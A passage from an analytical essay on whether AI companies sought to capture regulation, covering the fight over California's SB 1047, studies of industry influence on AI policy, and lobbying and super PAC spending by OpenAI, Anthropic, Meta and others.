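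Wiener accepted many of the changes and dropped the new division. On August 21 Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It acknowledged that the law would affect companies like itself while largely exempting smaller ones. It thought serious misuse might be possible in one to three years and detailed rules might make sense in two or three, so by its estimates the misuse could come before the rules.

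The trade associations opposed the bill more plainly. The California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), sent with other groups, called it "fundamentally flawed" and preferred a national approach. OpenAI and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz both had registered lobbyists working on the bill, according to Ghaffary (2024). The legislature passed it anyway, but Newsom vetoed it on September 29, objecting that it covered only the largest models when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

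Four of the five companies opposed SB 1047, which counts against the theory that they wanted regulation as a barrier to entry. The bill exempted small developers but would have applied to any well-funded newcomer, so a company that wanted to burden its rivals had some reason to like it. A defender of the theory could answer that a licence gives its holder an official approval to point to after an accident, whereas SB 1047 mainly imposed duties and exposed developers to lawsuits, and would have applied to the companies' next models almost at once. Either way, the episode suggests that the companies were more worried about being regulated themselves than hopeful that regulation would stop others.

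Anthropic's partial support for the bill fits its greater concern about risk, but its changes also made the bill much easier to comply with. OpenAI had professed a similar concern and opposed the bill even after those changes.

### Studies of corporate influence

Researchers who have studied the question more broadly have mostly found companies pushing for weaker rules. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts in early 2024, including congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. None of them then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Most feared that industry influence would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three mentioned companies using regulation to affect competition, and one of those three thought companies were not yet trying to do so. Most did not think American AI policy had already been captured by industry.

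The experts worried most about agenda-setting, which came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. It means influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, for example by telling them that regulation would let China win. Ordinary lobbying came up in 13. These are informed opinions from a small group and don't show how often the methods work. But the interviewees had seen private meetings that leave little public record, and according to the study, many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

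*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying to hiring former officials, and looks for them in 100 news articles published around the EU's negotiations on the AI Act and three international AI summits. It finds 249 instances, and the most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation. OpenAI used the same argument against SB 1047.

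The figure of 249 measures what journalists reported, not how much influence companies had. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture. Their method also does not distinguish self-serving arguments from correct ones. Regulation does sometimes stifle innovation, even when a company that says so stands to gain.

Written comments to agencies, which make up most of the 2023 documents, look less suspicious. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal requests and proposals about AI, and used language models to extract the sources each comment cited. After adjusting for length, they found that businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. This is the opposite of what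 we would expect if companies were overwhelming regulators with technical evidence.

Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators. However, they counted citations and did not measure whether officials were persuaded, and a company whose chief executive can get a meeting at the White House may be able to influence officials without having its comments cited.

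### Lobbying and election money

Federal disclosures show that OpenAI spent only about $260,000 on lobbying in 2023, the year it asked for licences, and $1.76 million in 2024. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000 over the same period. Meta spent more than $24 million in 2024, but that covered all its lobbying, including on privacy and children's safety. OpenAI, the company most often accused of trying to capture Washington, was therefore one of the smaller spenders, at least at first. But Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry had hired 85 per cent of the lobbyists working on AI in 2023.

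After the 2024 election, companies also gave money to please the new administration. Birhane and colleagues list $1 million each from Google and Meta as contributions to Donald Trump's campaign, but those payments went to his inauguration fund, since companies may not give directly to federal candidates. Microsoft gave the same amount, and Altman gave $1 million of his own. These gifts are hard to connect to any particular AI rule, because each company wanted many things from the government.

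The political groups formed in 2025 had a clearer purpose. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Andreessen Horowitz backed Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). It started with commitments of more than $100 million and supported a light national framework. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state safety bill for highly capable models. Brockman gave as an individual, so his donations are not OpenAI's official position, but he had co-written the company's 2023 proposal for international inspections. Andreessen had earlier compared executives like Brockman to bootleggers, but was now funding the same campaign. Meta set up separate super PACs to support candidates friendly to the industry.

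In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation is hard to explain as an attempt to avoid regulation, but a company that already spends heavily on safety would benefit if the law made its competitors do the same.
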